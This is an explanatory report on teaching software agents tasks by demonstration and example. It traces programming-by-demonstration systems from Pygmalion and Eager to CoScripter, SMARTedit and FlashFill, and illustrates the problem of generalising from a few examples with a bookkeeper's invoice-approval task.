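# Teaching agents tasks through demonstrations and worked examples

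## What it means to teach a task by showing it

To teach a computer by example, a person performs a task once or supplies finished examples of it, and the computer works out from these how to handle new cases. The alternative is to describe the task in a programming language or, now that software can act on ordinary sentences, in plain words. Researchers have built systems that learn from examples since the 1970s. In 2026 the learner is often an AI agent, which is a program that uses a language model to open files, operate applications and send messages on someone's behalf.

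Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm receives supplier invoices by email. The bookkeeper enters each one in the accounting software, then either files it for payment or forwards it to the manager for approval. Nobody at the firm has ever written down which invoices the manager should see. In practice the bookkeeper forwards any invoice of $1,000 or more, and also any invoice, however small, from a supplier the firm has not paid before. One morning's pile looks like this:

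| Supplier | Amount | Paid before? | What the bookkeeper does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate Roofing | $2,600 | Yes | Forwards it |
| Deane Stationery | $95 | Yes | Files it |
| Ostrow Catering | $240 | No | Forwards it |
| Kerr Cleaning | $310 | Yes | Files it |

The bookkeeper now wants an agent to take over and writes an instruction to forward every invoice of $1,000 or more to the manager and file the rest. The instruction is short and clear, but it mishandles the invoice from Ostrow Catering because the bookkeeper didn't think of new suppliers while writing it.

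### Four ways to show the job

The bookkeeper could instead record the screen while dealing with the morning's pile as usual. The result is a *demonstration*, a recorded performance of a task, given to show how it should be done. The recording includes many details that the written instruction leaves out, such as which field of the accounting software takes the invoice date and which folder the filed invoices go into. But it doesn't include the rule, since the figure of $1,000 never appears on the screen.

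The bookkeeper could also hand over last month's forwarding emails, or two folders of invoices, one forwarded and one filed. These are *example outputs*, finished pieces of work given, with or without their inputs, to show what the result should look like. They contain no steps, but they do show details of form that the instruction left out. For instance, the bookkeeper puts the supplier and the amount in the subject line and writes the manager a single sentence. The glossary that Myers, Smith and colleagues drew up for early research in this field separates systems that learn from a trace of the user's actions, as in a demonstration, from systems that use only inputs and outputs, as in example outputs.

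A *worked example* gives an input, its correct output, and the steps or reasons that lead from one to the other. The bookkeeper might write: "Ostrow Catering, $240. Not in our supplier list, so we have never paid them. Forward it, even though the amount is small." This comes closest to the written instruction because part of the rule is put into words. But the example is still about one caterer, and the agent has to see that the same reason applies to every other supplier missing from the list.

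Finally, the bookkeeper could let the agent start from the faulty instruction and step in when the agent makes a mistake. Suppose the agent files a $180 invoice from a locksmith the firm has never used, and the bookkeeper moves it to the manager's queue. That move is a *correction*, a change a person makes to an agent's work, taken as evidence of what the person wanted. In Anthropic's guide to running a weekly marketing review with its Claude model, the user finishes by asking Claude what should carry over to the next week. Claude then goes back through the work and records what the user changed, and why, in a saved file.

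When a person teaches a task by showing it, the agent has to work out at least part of the rule from the cases it sees, instead of being given the rule in writing and working out the cases from that.

### From the example to the next case

However the bookkeeper shows the job, the software has to record the demonstration, decide which details matter, and apply the result to new invoices. St. Amant, Zettlemoyer and colleagues describe the same sequence in *Visual Generalization in Programming by Example*, where the system records a user's actions, produces a generalised program from them, and later uses the program on analogous cases. A small example from Myers, in *Demonstrational Interfaces*, includes all three steps. A user who wants to delete every file whose name ends in ".ps" drags "xyz.ps" to the trash, then "abcd.ps". The system records the two similar actions, guesses that the shared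 ending is the detail that matters, and offers to delete the remaining files with that ending.

A recorder can capture the wrong details of a demonstration. Myers describes Macintosh macro recorders that could save only raw mouse and keyboard events, such as a press of the mouse button at certain coordinates, and might not record which icon was there. If the icon had moved by the time the user replayed the macro, the click landed on something else. Recordings that developers collect for today's agents have a related weakness. *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026) describes them as mainly records of low-level actions, which often leave out what the user intended or planned.

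Deciding what matters is harder. If the bookkeeper clicks the third message in the inbox and forwards it, the click could mean "the third message", "the message from Ostrow Catering" or "any message from a supplier we have not paid before", and these rules would select different invoices tomorrow. Cypher, Kosbie and Maulsby write in *Characterizing PBD Systems* that the system must determine why the user selected that particular object, so that it can select the appropriate one when the context has changed. Myers and his co-authors point out in their glossary that the user normally gives no reason while clicking, and they call generalisation "the primary challenge of demonstrational systems". Even a sizeable set of invoices can fit many different rules.

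Part of this work is deciding which values in a demonstration should change from one use to the next. These values, such as a date or a name, are called *parameters*. In the invoice job, the supplier, the amount and the invoice date are parameters, but the manager's email address stays the same unless the firm hires a new manager. OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, the manual for a feature that turns a recorded task into instructions for the Codex agent, advises users to say before they start recording which inputs might vary. Users then supply new values on later runs, such as the date range of a report.

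A system can leave these decisions to the person or make them itself. In SmallStar, one of the early systems that Cypher and colleagues survey, the user picked a description from a list to explain why an object was the right one. Other systems guess. Myers points out that a system that guesses can propose a wrong action even when the user has made no mistake, while one that the user tells everything will act correctly as long as the user makes no mistakes and the software has no bugs.

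When the agent gets a different pile on another day, it has to find the item that corresponds to Ostrow's invoice. It may also meet something the examples didn't cover, such as a credit note or an invoice in another currency. Cypher and colleagues report that several of the early systems stopped at such a point and handed control back to the user.

### Agents, context and skill files

A language model is a program that has learned to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text. Developers turn the model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model receives the user's request and a list of available actions, and writes one of them, such as "open the first invoice". Ordinary software performs the action and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes the next action, and the loop repeats until the job is finished. A *computer-use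 agent* operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does, so it can work in an accounting package that can't be controlled any other way.

The model's *context* is everything it has in front of it at a given step. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents* lists system instructions, tools, external data and the message history as the usual contents. Unlike a new colleague, the model does not remember the bookkeeper's demonstration from one session to the next. The demonstration affects tomorrow's work only if tomorrow's context includes the examples themselves or a text that someone has made from them.

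The common form for such a text is the *skill file*: a saved document, often called SKILL.md, that tells an agent when and how to carry out a task. Anthropic developed the format and released it as an open standard in December 2025. In Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) the comparison is with an onboarding guide for a new hire. For the invoice job, a skill file might read:

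```
---
name: invoice-approval
description: Sort new supplier invoices and forward those the manager must approve.
---
Input: the folder of new invoices.
1. Enter each invoice in the accounting software.
2. Look up the supplier in the supplier list.
3. If the amount is $1,000 or more, or the supplier is not
   in the list, forward the invoice to the manager.
4. File all other invoices for payment.
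Example: Ostrow Catering, $240, not in the list: forward.
```

According to Agent Skills, the website of the standard, an agent starts up with only the name and description of each skill in its context. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions and follows them, opening any other files or running any scripts in the skill's folder that they call for. This keeps the context small even when an agent has many skills. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* limits the description to 200 characters and warns that Claude uses it to decide when the skill applies, so Claude may never read a good procedure if its description is vague.

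A skill file can combine the two ways of specifying work. It is a written instruction, but the recording features that OpenAI and Anthropic offer in 2026 both produce one from a demonstration. The bookkeeper can then change $1,000 to $1,500 in the file without performing the task again. The same help page from Anthropic recommends adding example inputs and outputs, like the last line above, so the file can contain cases as well as the rule.

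### Examples for a task and examples for training

Developers also use demonstrations to train the models themselves, and the two uses are easy to confuse because the demonstrations can look identical. *CUA-Suite* (2026), a collection for training computer-use agents, contains about 10,000 tasks that people performed across 87 applications. The recordings total about 55 hours, or roughly twenty seconds per task, and have written annotations averaging 497 words per step. Training on such a collection changes the model's internal numerical settings, and everyone who uses the model then gets the changed version.

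Meta set out to gather material of this kind from its own staff. In April 2026 it told US employees that it would install software to capture their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work applications, along with occasional screenshots, according to memos seen by Reuters and reported in Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Meta explained in an internal announcement that models still lacked some basic ways in which people use computers, like choosing from dropdown menus. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the program, and that Meta suspended it after an engineer found that the collected data, including private conversations, could be opened across the company. Meta has not said whether it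 trained any model on the recordings.

When an employee picks a date from a menu under such a program, the recording is evidence of how people in general operate menus, not of which date to pick next time. The bookkeeper's recording is a request, and it shows what one person at one firm wants done with invoices. It goes into the model's context and doesn't change the model itself. Training still matters to the bookkeeper indirectly, because an agent that already knows what an invoice is and how a dropdown works needs to learn only the firm's own way of doing things. The rest of this report covers examples that a person gives for a particular task.

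### Why people show rather than tell

Until recently, much of the appeal of teaching a computer by demonstration was that the alternative was programming. Myers, writing decades before language models, observed that most computer users could not write programs, and that people make fewer errors when they work through a problem on a concrete example than in the abstract. The first reason matters much less now that agents accept instructions in ordinary sentences. A more prominent reason now is that people often cannot put into words what they do.

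Li, Ning and colleagues (2025), whose system *ALLOY* learns web tasks from demonstrations, write that people have "muscle memory" for their routine work online. People know how to do these tasks but find it tiring to describe them in detail. The detail they leave out is often a preference about how to proceed, such as always choosing direct flights over the cheapest ones, which they may never have stated.

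*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much three experts left out when teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. Researchers filmed the lessons and compared the transcripts with a full list of steps, which they had compiled with the help of three other surgeons. On average, the experts left out 10 of 14 items of clinical knowledge, 14 of 27 actions and 3.6 of 5 decisions. In interviews about the same procedure, they described 20 of 46 steps unprompted and 31 of 46 when questioned systematically. Three teachers and one operation make a very small sample, but *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* similarly reports that medical experts in general omit about 70 per cent of critical decisions, and attributes the omissions to experience that has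 become largely unconscious.

The transcripts contained only what the experts said. A camera would capture many of the missing actions, but it would show much less of the decisions behind them. After some years in the job, the bookkeeper knows the firm's suppliers by heart and forwards Ostrow's $240 invoice to the manager without looking anything up, so the recording doesn't show why. Anthropic therefore tells people to talk while they record a task, so that they can explain why they skip a step or how they choose between two options. OpenAI asks them to add their "hidden preferences" to the finished skill, including naming conventions and the points where they make decisions.

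## How programs learned from watching users before language models

The oldest widely used programs that learn from watching a user are macro recorders. The user records a task and names the recording, and the computer then repeats the sequence on request. Researchers who wanted more than repetition developed *programming by demonstration* (PBD), which means creating a reusable program by performing the task while the computer records and generalises it. Maulsby and Turransky's *A Programming by Demonstration Chronology* traces the phrase to 1978 and lists dozens of systems built between 1970 and 1993. Most of these systems recorded actions well enough, but they differed in whether the user or the computer decided what the actions meant.

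### Why literal replay breaks

Macros work well in text editors. Myers counts only three new commands that an Emacs user has to learn: start recording, stop recording and run the macro. Halbert (1984), in *Programming by Example*, explains why the same method works much less well with a mouse. When a user types "delete *.BAS", the recorded keystrokes include a description of which files to delete. If the user instead picks out the same files by eye and drags them to the trash, the recording contains only screen positions, which go out of date when icons move.

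Better recorders fixed part of this problem. QuicKeys2, a 1987 Macintosh product, could find a menu item by name instead of location, but it still couldn't generalize from one case to the next. *Eager* (Cypher, 1991) gives the example of a user who selects "William" in "Dear William" and then "Mrs. Julie Kincaid" in "Dear Mrs. Julie Kincaid". A macro recorder can't go on to select "Ms. Atkins" in the third letter, because it can't form the rule "all the words after Dear". Similarly, a macro of the bookkeeper forwarding Ostrow's invoice would, at best, find Ostrow's invoice and forward it again.

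### Pygmalion and programming on concrete values

*Pygmalion* (Smith, 1975) presented a visual programming environment designed to address a problem with programming itself. Programmers normally write instructions for a situation that doesn't exist yet, so they have to imagine the values the program will handle. A typical error is dividing by a number that turns out to be zero. In Pygmalion, the programmer picked an actual value and worked out the answer on the screen while the computer recorded each operation.

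Smith, in a later chapter also titled *Pygmalion*, demonstrates the method on the factorial function, which multiplies a whole number by every smaller whole number down to 1. For 6, the result is 720. The programmer types 6 into an empty function, and since the function has no instructions yet, the computer stops and prompts the programmer for the next step. The programmer tests whether 6 equals 1, which is false. For the "false" branch, the programmer subtracts 1 and passes the resulting 5 to a second copy of the same unfinished function. This copy repeats the recorded steps on 5, the next does so on 4, and so on down to 1, where the test is true. The computer stops again because nothing is recorded for the "true" branch, and the programmer types in the answer, 1. The programmer then shows how to multiply 2 by that answer. Both branches are now complete, so the computer does the remaining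 multiplications and reaches 720.

A little evidence suggests that the concrete values helped. Gael Curry built a similar system in which the programmer worked with symbols such as "n" instead of numbers. Curry reported making the same errors that Smith wanted to prevent, because the actual values were not visible.

But the example didn't supply the whole program. The programmer can see that 6 is not 1, and includes the test only because the program will later run on other numbers. Smith admits that only experienced programmers are good at this kind of planning. Henry Lieberman's Tinker, a system from 1979, let the user handle one case at a time instead. When a new case needed different treatment, Tinker prompted the user for a test to distinguish it from the earlier ones. Such a system could have prompted the bookkeeper to explain what made Ostrow's $240 invoice different from Deane's $95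 one, which is a much easier question than "what is your rule?"

Pygmalion ran on a machine with 64 kilobytes of memory, and Smith recalls that it could compute the factorial of 3 but ran out of memory on 4. He later called it a toy system, and said the same of the programming-by-demonstration systems that had followed it by then.

### SmallStar leaves the generalising to the user

Between 1980 and 1984 Halbert built SmallStar, a simulation of the Xerox Star office computer, for people who worked with documents and folders all day but did not program. In *SmallStar*, Halbert explains why the system did not try to infer what the user meant. Suppose a list contains the files A.BAS, LETTER.TXT and A1.BAS, and the user deletes the first and the third. The user may want to delete every file ending in .BAS, only those that also begin with A, or every file that begins with A. All three rules fit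 the two deletions, so the computer can only guess which one the user meant.

SmallStar instead recorded a fixed default and let the user change it afterwards. If someone moved a document named "Treaty" out of a folder, the program would look for a document named "Treaty" next time. The user could then open a form and choose the first document in the folder, any document, or one that the program would prompt for on each run, which made the document a parameter. An earlier version asked for these choices during recording, but Halbert found this distracting and moved them to the end.

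Users added conditions in the same way. In one of Halbert's examples, a mail room sends items fourth class unless they weigh less than a pound. The user records a single case, changing "Fourth" to "First" on a form and printing it. Then the user selects the step that should be conditional, wraps it in an "if", and enters the test that the weight is below 1. The bookkeeper could have added the $1,000 limit this way, even though no recording would have shown the figure.

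Halbert tried SmallStar with five experienced users of the real Star. One built a program to merge two documents, then found and corrected two errors in it with a little coaching. Another couldn't select the two newest documents in a folder because the form had no option for it. The same user also began recording before working out what the task was, and got stuck partway through. All five said they would use the feature if Star had it. Halbert had taught each of them personally and calls the trials informal. The trials are therefore better evidence that office workers could understand the idea than that they could write correct programs alone.

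SmallStar also depended on the user knowing the rule. A bookkeeper who forgot about new suppliers when writing the instruction would probably forget them again when filling in the form.

### Peridot and Metamouse guess from the example

In *Peridot*, Myers describes the program of the same name as one of the first to build inference from examples into its user interface. Designers used it to create menus, scroll bars and other screen controls by drawing them. Once the designer had positioned two items of a menu, Peridot guessed that the remaining items should continue the list and that the border should be big enough for all of them. It asked the designer to confirm each guess.

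Myers tested Peridot on five programmers and five non-programmers. After about an hour and a half of instruction, all ten could make menus and similar controls. A menu with a custom appearance took them about 15 minutes, while the most experienced programmers took one to eight hours to code one. The users did not seem to mind that Peridot sometimes guessed wrong.

These results are good largely because the job is narrow. Items in a menu can be related in a limited number of ways, and the designer sees at once if the border is too small. Myers contrasts this with Autoprogrammer, a 1970s system that tried to infer programs of any kind from recorded steps. It often guessed wrong, and users had to study the finished programs to check whether they were correct.

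Objects in a drawing can be related in many more ways than items in a menu. Maulsby and Witten's *An Instructible Agent for Programming by Demonstration* describes Metamouse, which learned repetitive edits to drawings of boxes and lines. The user taught a cartoon turtle called Basil. To keep the number of possible rules manageable, Basil considered only objects that touched. It didn't detect height or spacing, so the user had to draw extra lines to show them to Basil.

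To sort boxes by height, for example, a user draws a horizontal line below them and drags it upwards until it meets the top of the shortest box. Metamouse marks each point of contact with a tack, black if it rates the contact as important and white if not, and the user can click a tack to change the rating. The user then moves the shortest box into place and picks up the line again. Metamouse recognises the repetition and offers to continue. It stops when the line meets no more boxes.

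Hardly any users thought of the moving line. Maulsby and Witten had planned a larger study but stopped after seven people (three programmers, three geologists and a graphic designer) because the need for changes was already overwhelming. Only one of the seven, a programmer, made a moving tool, and for a different task. The users were puzzled about how to express height through touch, and several said they would rather just tell Basil what they meant. Metamouse also couldn't start a loop on an object it had already encountered. One geologist gave a good demonstration, using a clever wedge to set the gaps between boxes, but the wedge crossed most of the boxes when it was first drawn. This alone prevented Metamouse from automating the task, and the geologist had no way of knowing what was wrong.

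### Eager waits for a pattern

Peridot and Metamouse required the user to stop and teach them, but Cypher's Eager, built at Apple, ran constantly in the background without asking the user anything. It worked in HyperCard, a Macintosh program that kept information on cards arranged in stacks. Suppose a user wants to list the subjects of mail messages in a stack, where each card holds one message. The user copies the subject "Trial info" from one card, pastes it into the list, then does the same with "Some more good ideas" from the next card.

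HyperCard reported each action to Eager as a command with its details, so that Eager never had to interpret raw clicks. When the second copy command arrived, Eager searched the history for a similar one and compared the two:

| Detail | First message | Second message | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Copy text | Copy text | The same |
| Card | 2 | 3 | The next card |
| Line | 1 | 1 | The same |
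| First word copied | 2 | 2 | The same |
| Last word copied | 3 | 5 | The last word on the line |

In the last row, the numbers 3 and 5 could start many sequences, but HyperCard also reported that the first line had three words and the second had five. Eager could therefore infer that the user was copying everything from the second word to the end.

Eager then treated the second copy command as the start of a second round and compared each later action with the corresponding action in the first. If every pair fitted a pattern, a small icon of a cat appeared, and Eager began highlighting in green the menu item, button or text it predicted the user would select next. On the third message, the whole subject would already be highlighted. If the user selected something else, Eager used this as a new example and revised its program. Once the highlights had been right often enough, the user could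 click on the cat, and Eager would write a program in HyperCard's language and run it through to the last card in the stack.

Eager's matching allowed for some variation in the user's actions. It accepted 50, 72 and 91 as a sequence rising by 20 from 50, with an error of up to 2, because people don't place objects on a screen exactly. It also ignored differences in how the user got from card to card.

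Cypher gave three repetitive tasks to seven people who had never heard of Eager and told them nothing about it. They performed 17 of the 21 tasks correctly, and Eager found the pattern in all 17. Three people clicked the icon as soon as it appeared, three did a few more steps by hand first, and one never clicked it. All seven were uncomfortable when Eager took over. In response, Cypher made Eager save a copy of the cards before changing them and added a mode that paused before each action.

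The three users who clicked immediately didn't check whether the highlights were right, so the main safeguard didn't help them. Even a careful user couldn't tell when the program would stop, because the highlights showed only the next action. Cypher imagines a user who expects a system to delete all the documents in a folder, only to see it continue through the whole disk. Eager avoided this by stopping at the end of the first stack.

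Eager could not learn conditions either. If an action didn't match its counterpart, Eager detected no repetition. In the bookkeeper's case, the result could be a wrong suggestion, which is worse than none. The bookkeeper happens to forward the first and third of the morning's four invoices and file the second and fourth. A program that matches actions by their order could treat each pair of invoices as one round, which fits everything the bookkeeper has done so far. It would then offer to forward the fifth invoice and file the sixth, regardless of amount or supplier.

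A successor called Familiar could learn some conditions, but its behaviour shows how easily a program can take the right action by following the wrong rule. *Domain-Independent Programming by Demonstration in Existing Applications*, by Paynter and Witten, describes a user sorting files into one folder for word-processor documents and another for spreadsheets. After three examples, Familiar proposed creating a new folder for every file. The user rejected that, and Familiar then correctly moved the next file, a spreadsheet, into the spreadsheet folder. It did so only because the previous file had gone there, and it was about to send a word-processor document to the same place. After the user moved that document by hand, Familiar learned to choose the folder by file type and sorted the remaining files in 135 rounds.

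### CoScripter and Rousillon on the web

By the 2000s much routine office work had moved into the browser, where a program can identify a page's buttons and text boxes by reading its code. CoScripter, developed at IBM, used this to record actions as readable text. *Why PBD Systems Fail* (Lau, 2008) describes how a user could search a property site once and get a bulleted list of the actions, such as clicking a button with a certain name. The user could change the script by editing the text and share it with colleagues, who could read what it would do before running it.

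CoScripter thus offered the readable program that Halbert had wanted, in something close to the language people already used to talk about web pages. But the steps had no strict grammar, so the software had to interpret each line against whatever page was open, and it sometimes chose the wrong action. After one such mistake in the middle of a script, the remaining steps usually went wrong too. Lau saw users become confused when CoScripter reported success without having done the task. Few people watched closely enough to notice the error.

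Rousillon, which Chasins, Mueller and Bodik presented in 2018, applied demonstration to collecting data from websites. The user shows how to fill in the first row of a table, for instance by copying an author's name from a list, opening the author's page and copying the title and year of one publication. Rousillon identifies the lists these items belong to and writes a program with the loops needed to collect the other rows. The program is in Helena, a language for automating web pages, and the user can view and edit it. As with Peridot's menus, the task limits what the demonstration could mean, because a person who starts a table by copying the first item in a list almost certainly wants the rest of the list.

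### How much a system should guess

Programming by demonstration (PBD) did not become a normal way to use a computer. Myers found no large-scale commercial use in the early 1990s. In the foreword to *Watch What I Do* (1993), a collection of the field's work, Kay observed that there were macro recorders of every kind but ordinary users still weren't programming. Some years later, in the introduction to a second collection, Lieberman suggested that the first real market might be children, who had taken to programs for building their own games and simulations. In 2008, Lau wrote that no PBD technology had yet been widely adopted.

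Researchers disagreed about whether guessing was the cause. At a conference panel in 1991, Ben Shneiderman argued that when a computer makes complex inferences, "the users lose control" and can no longer predict what it will do. Myers replied that applications had become too complicated for users to specify everything, so the computer had to infer the rest, and that good feedback would address Shneiderman's concerns. But he acknowledged that feedback interrupts people, that wrong guesses need an undo, and that a wrong guess nobody notices leaves an error in the program. Demonstrating is also sometimes slower than using a menu. To show that a click should toggle a setting, a user has to demonstrate it once from "on" and once from "off", while choosing "toggle" from a menu would take a second.

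The studies offer some support for each side. Peridot's users tolerated wrong guesses that they could see and reject. Eager's users became uneasy once it began to act without them, even though it gave them continuous feedback.

In *Demonstrating the Hidden Features That Make an Application Work*, McDaniel thought the argument about guessing left out an earlier problem, which is that some of the reasons for a person's actions never appear on the screen. A chess bishop's appearance, for example, doesn't show that it moves only diagonally. A system that watches quietly in the background can't ask about such things, so McDaniel expected it to learn only very simple behaviour. McDaniel's system for building games, Gamut, let the user give hints by drawing objects that players would never see, to stand for hidden facts, and by highlighting whatever mattered at that point in the demonstration. For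 the bookkeeper, the hidden fact is whether the supplier is on the list. Opening the list and pointing to the place where Ostrow's name is missing would improve the recording more than adding several invoices.

On this view, the user still does the hard part of programming, and the computer only makes the result easier to write down. That is much less than many programming-by-demonstration systems seemed to offer. This view also explains why Metamouse's users got stuck. They knew what they wanted but had no natural way to represent it.

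### Why the approach did not spread

Lau blames usability more than accuracy, based on three systems she and her colleagues had built: CoScripter, SMARTedit and Sheepdog. SMARTedit, a text editor, stopped making predictions if the user made a mistake in an example, and the user had to start again. Sheepdog learned how to repair network settings on Windows laptops by recording experts at work.

Sheepdog's learned procedure was a statistical model that nobody could read, and people could find out what it would do only by running it. The system administrators it was meant for were afraid of sending a client something that might wipe a hard disk. Lau points out that 99 per cent accuracy is not reassuring if the remaining 1 per cent can be destructive. Correcting the model was also laborious because it required recording another complete demonstration and retraining.

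Modugno, Corbett and Myers (1995), in *Evaluating Program Representation in a Demonstrational Visual Shell*, showed that people with no programming experience could create programs by demonstration and understand them, whether the programs were displayed as pictures or text. None of Metamouse's users, however, had wanted to see a listing, perhaps because less was at stake. They could easily spot and undo a misplaced box, so watching the turtle was enough, whereas an administrator needs to know what a procedure will do before it runs on a client's machine.

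Better displays would not have solved the harder problem of missing conditions. A demonstration follows one path, so it contains no steps for any other. SmallStar's users had to add the other path by editing, and Tinker's users had to state the test. Cypher explains why Eager attempted neither. When an action breaks the pattern, the user may be following a condition, or may be making a personal choice that no program could reproduce, such as deleting the names of people who are no longer friends. Allowing for both possibilities would have greatly increased the number of possible interpretations. Yet much office work consists of applying conditions, including all of the bookkeeper's decision about what the manager should see.

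Teaching a system also had to be worth the effort, which Lau says includes starting the system, teaching it and supervising it. Say the bookkeeper spends ten minutes teaching a system to handle invoices that take thirty seconds each by hand. The bookkeeper recovers that time after 20 invoices, or after 30 if each one takes ten seconds to check. A single undetected mistake could outweigh all the time saved. SMARTedit's users felt they could finish simple edits faster by hand, and several CoScripter users complained that finding the right script took longer than doing the task.

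Nearly all of these systems also ran only in special research software, as Paynter and Witten note. Eager needed changes to both the operating system and the application, and was demonstrated only with HyperCard. The core of Metamouse's learning system took about 1,000 of its 11,000 lines of code, and connecting it to one simple drawing program took more than that. Few people outside a laboratory ever had the chance to use a PBD system in their ordinary applications, so it is hard to say how far usability alone was to blame.

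Cypher, who worked on CoScripter after Eager, writes on a personal home page that with large language models "my dream of End User Programming has come true", and that vibe coding, in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and a model writes it, already exceeds what Cypher had imagined. Cypher had preferred demonstration as a way to let non-programmers create programs. Vibe coding relies mostly on descriptions, so the resulting program can miss new suppliers, just as the bookkeeper's written instruction did.

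## Why a few examples fit many different rules

The four invoices in the bookkeeper's pile fit the firm's real practice, but they also fit the alternating pattern that a program matching actions by their order might find. They also fit a rule nobody at the firm would think of, forwarding invoices from suppliers whose names begin with N through Z. The invoices from Northgate and Ostrow went to the manager, while those from Deane and Kerr did not.

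A longer recording would probably eliminate those two rules, but others would still fit. There is always a rule that matches the bookkeeper's decision on every recorded invoice and does anything with the next one. Similarly, Chan and Cotterell (2026) point out in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* that infinitely many programs agree with any finite set of examples but disagree on other inputs. A learner therefore needs a reason beyond the examples to prefer one rule to another.

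### How each example removes rules

A *candidate rule* is one of the possible rules that a learner considers as the meaning of the examples. The *version space* is the set of candidate rules that agree with every example seen so far. Suppose a learner starts with seven candidate rules for the invoices and goes through the pile in order:

| Candidate rule: forward an invoice if... | Removed by |
|---|---|
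| the supplier is new | Northgate (forwarded, but paid before) |
| it is an invoice of any kind | Deane (filed) |
| the amount is $1,000 or more | Ostrow (forwarded at $240) |
| the amount is $200 or more | Kerr (filed at $310) |
| the amount is $1,000 or more, or the supplier is new | Still in the version space |
| it is first, third, fifth and so on in the pile | Still in the version space |
| the supplier's name begins with N to Z | Still in the version space |

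Each invoice eliminates one rule, leaving three. The first is a large family of rules, because the examples don't determine the exact limit. The bookkeeper filed Kerr's $310 invoice and forwarded Northgate's for $2,600, so any limit from $311 to $2,600 would fit, which makes 2,290 rules in whole dollars. These rules can give different results for new invoices. If tomorrow's post includes a $700 invoice from Palmer Print, a longtime supplier, the bookkeeper would file it under the firm's real rule but forward it under the alphabetical rule or a $500 limit.

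The learner could choose only among the seven rules it started with. It had to rule out the alphabetical rule because that rule was on the list, and no number of invoices would have led it to the real rule if that rule had been missing. Lau, Wolfman and colleagues (2001), in *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra*, call this restriction the learner's bias. A stronger bias means fewer candidate rules, so the learner needs fewer examples but is more likely to exclude the right rule from the start.

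They also cite a standard result on how many examples are enough. Let |H| be the number of candidate rules and suppose that the examples are a random sample. With at least

(1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln (1/δ))

examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every rule left in the version space is wrong on no more than a fraction ε of new cases. For 1,000 candidate rules, an error rate of at most 10 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, this comes to about 100 examples. For a million rules it comes to about 170. The number grows slowly, but it is far more than people will supply. In a small study by Lau and colleagues, users did not want to demonstrate a task more than once or twice. After one or two demonstrations many rules remain, and the system has to choose among them.

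### How SMARTedit stores and weighs its candidates

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell devised the original version spaces, which dealt with yes-or-no questions such as whether to forward an invoice. SMARTedit, the text editor that learned repetitive edits from demonstrations, needed rules with more complicated results, such as a new cursor position or a changed document, and there were far too many of these rules to list. Lau and colleagues solved both problems with version space algebra, which builds a large version space out of small ones.

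The algebra has three operations. A *union* pools alternatives. For example, the user may have moved the cursor to a certain row and column or to a certain piece of text, and SMARTedit keeps both possibilities. A *join* combines rules that work together, so a three-step program is a join of three version spaces. A *transform* adapts a general rule to a particular use, such as turning "add 1 to a number" into "move down one row".

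Joins save the most work. If each of three steps has 100 candidate rules, there are a million possible programs. As long as the choice at one step doesn't restrict the choice at another, SMARTedit can store three separate lists with a total of 300 entries. It can also shorten some of the lists. When the cursor stops in front of some text, the user may have been looking for the next character, the next two characters, or any longer stretch. SMARTedit stores only the shortest and longest text that fit, since everything in between also fits.

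Lau and colleagues show the system at work on a web page from which a user wants to delete all the comments. These are notes in the page's code that visitors don't see, and each begins with the same four-character mark. The user moves the cursor to the first comment and deletes it. The word "sample" happens to stand just before that comment, so the first move fits many descriptions, including:

- go to row 4, column 21;
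- go forward 42 characters;
- go to the end of the next "sample";
- go to the end of the next "ample";
- go to the next comment mark.

SMARTedit gives each candidate a probability, based on weights that its designers chose. They thought that people look for a piece of text more often than for a row and column, and they gave the highest weight to pieces of text five characters long. The system adds up the probabilities of all the candidates that lead to the same place. On the second round it wrongly moved the cursor to the end of the word "example" in the next paragraph, which had a probability of 36 per cent, while the right place came second with 26 per cent. The weights favoured "ample", which has five characters, over the comment mark, which has four.

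The user asked for another guess and accepted it, which removed "ample", "sample" and the row-and-column rules from the version space. On the third comment, SMARTedit chose the right place with 93 per cent confidence. "Ample" had fitted everything the user had done before the first guess, so that guess was not a malfunction.

In tests on 30 editing tasks, SMARTedit learned 18 from one or two demonstrations. One of its developers gave the demonstrations, so less experienced users might need more. Reformatting a long list of numbers took the most demonstrations, 19. SMARTedit had ranked a wrong rule above the right one, and the two rules made the same predictions until the nineteenth item, which ran over the end of a row. If that item had come earlier, three demonstrations would have been enough, so the choice of examples can matter more than their number.

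A mistaken example rules out the right rule. SMARTedit gave zero probability to any rule that disagreed with a demonstration, so it stopped making predictions after a user made a mistake.

### How FlashFill chooses one program

Unlike SMARTedit, which learned from the steps of a task, FlashFill needs only pairs of inputs and desired outputs. Creating a program from such pairs is called *programming by example*. Gulwani (2011) describes the method in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, and Microsoft Excel has included it since the 2013 version, according to *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025).

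Gulwani had noticed that people on spreadsheet help forums usually explained what they wanted by giving examples. One user needed to extract phone numbers from long product lines. An expert's first program took the 12 characters after the first closing bracket, but the second line had no bracket. The next program found the first hyphen and took three characters before it and eight after it, but this failed on the third line, which contained the name "GEDA-MARY". The third program worked by looking for groups of three, three and four characters with hyphens between them. Each failed program had fitted every example the expert had seen by then. Exchanges like this could take days, and FlashFill was meant to take over the expert's part.

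Its programs use a small language of text operations. They can copy a piece of the input, insert fixed text, join pieces, repeat a step, and treat different kinds of input differently. A program identifies a piece of the input by where it starts and ends, such as "from the first number to the end of the text".

Even this small language allows a huge number of programs. Suppose the input is "(425)-706-7709" and the output is "425-706-7709". A program could build the 12-character output from consecutive pieces in 2,048 different ways. It could also obtain each piece in several ways. For example, "706" is both the second number and the text between the two hyphens. FlashFill avoids listing these combinations by working out once how to produce each of the output's 78 possible pieces, which are distinguished by where they start and end. It stores the results in a graph, with a point for every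 position in the output and an arrow for every piece. Any path from the first point to the last is a program that fits the example.

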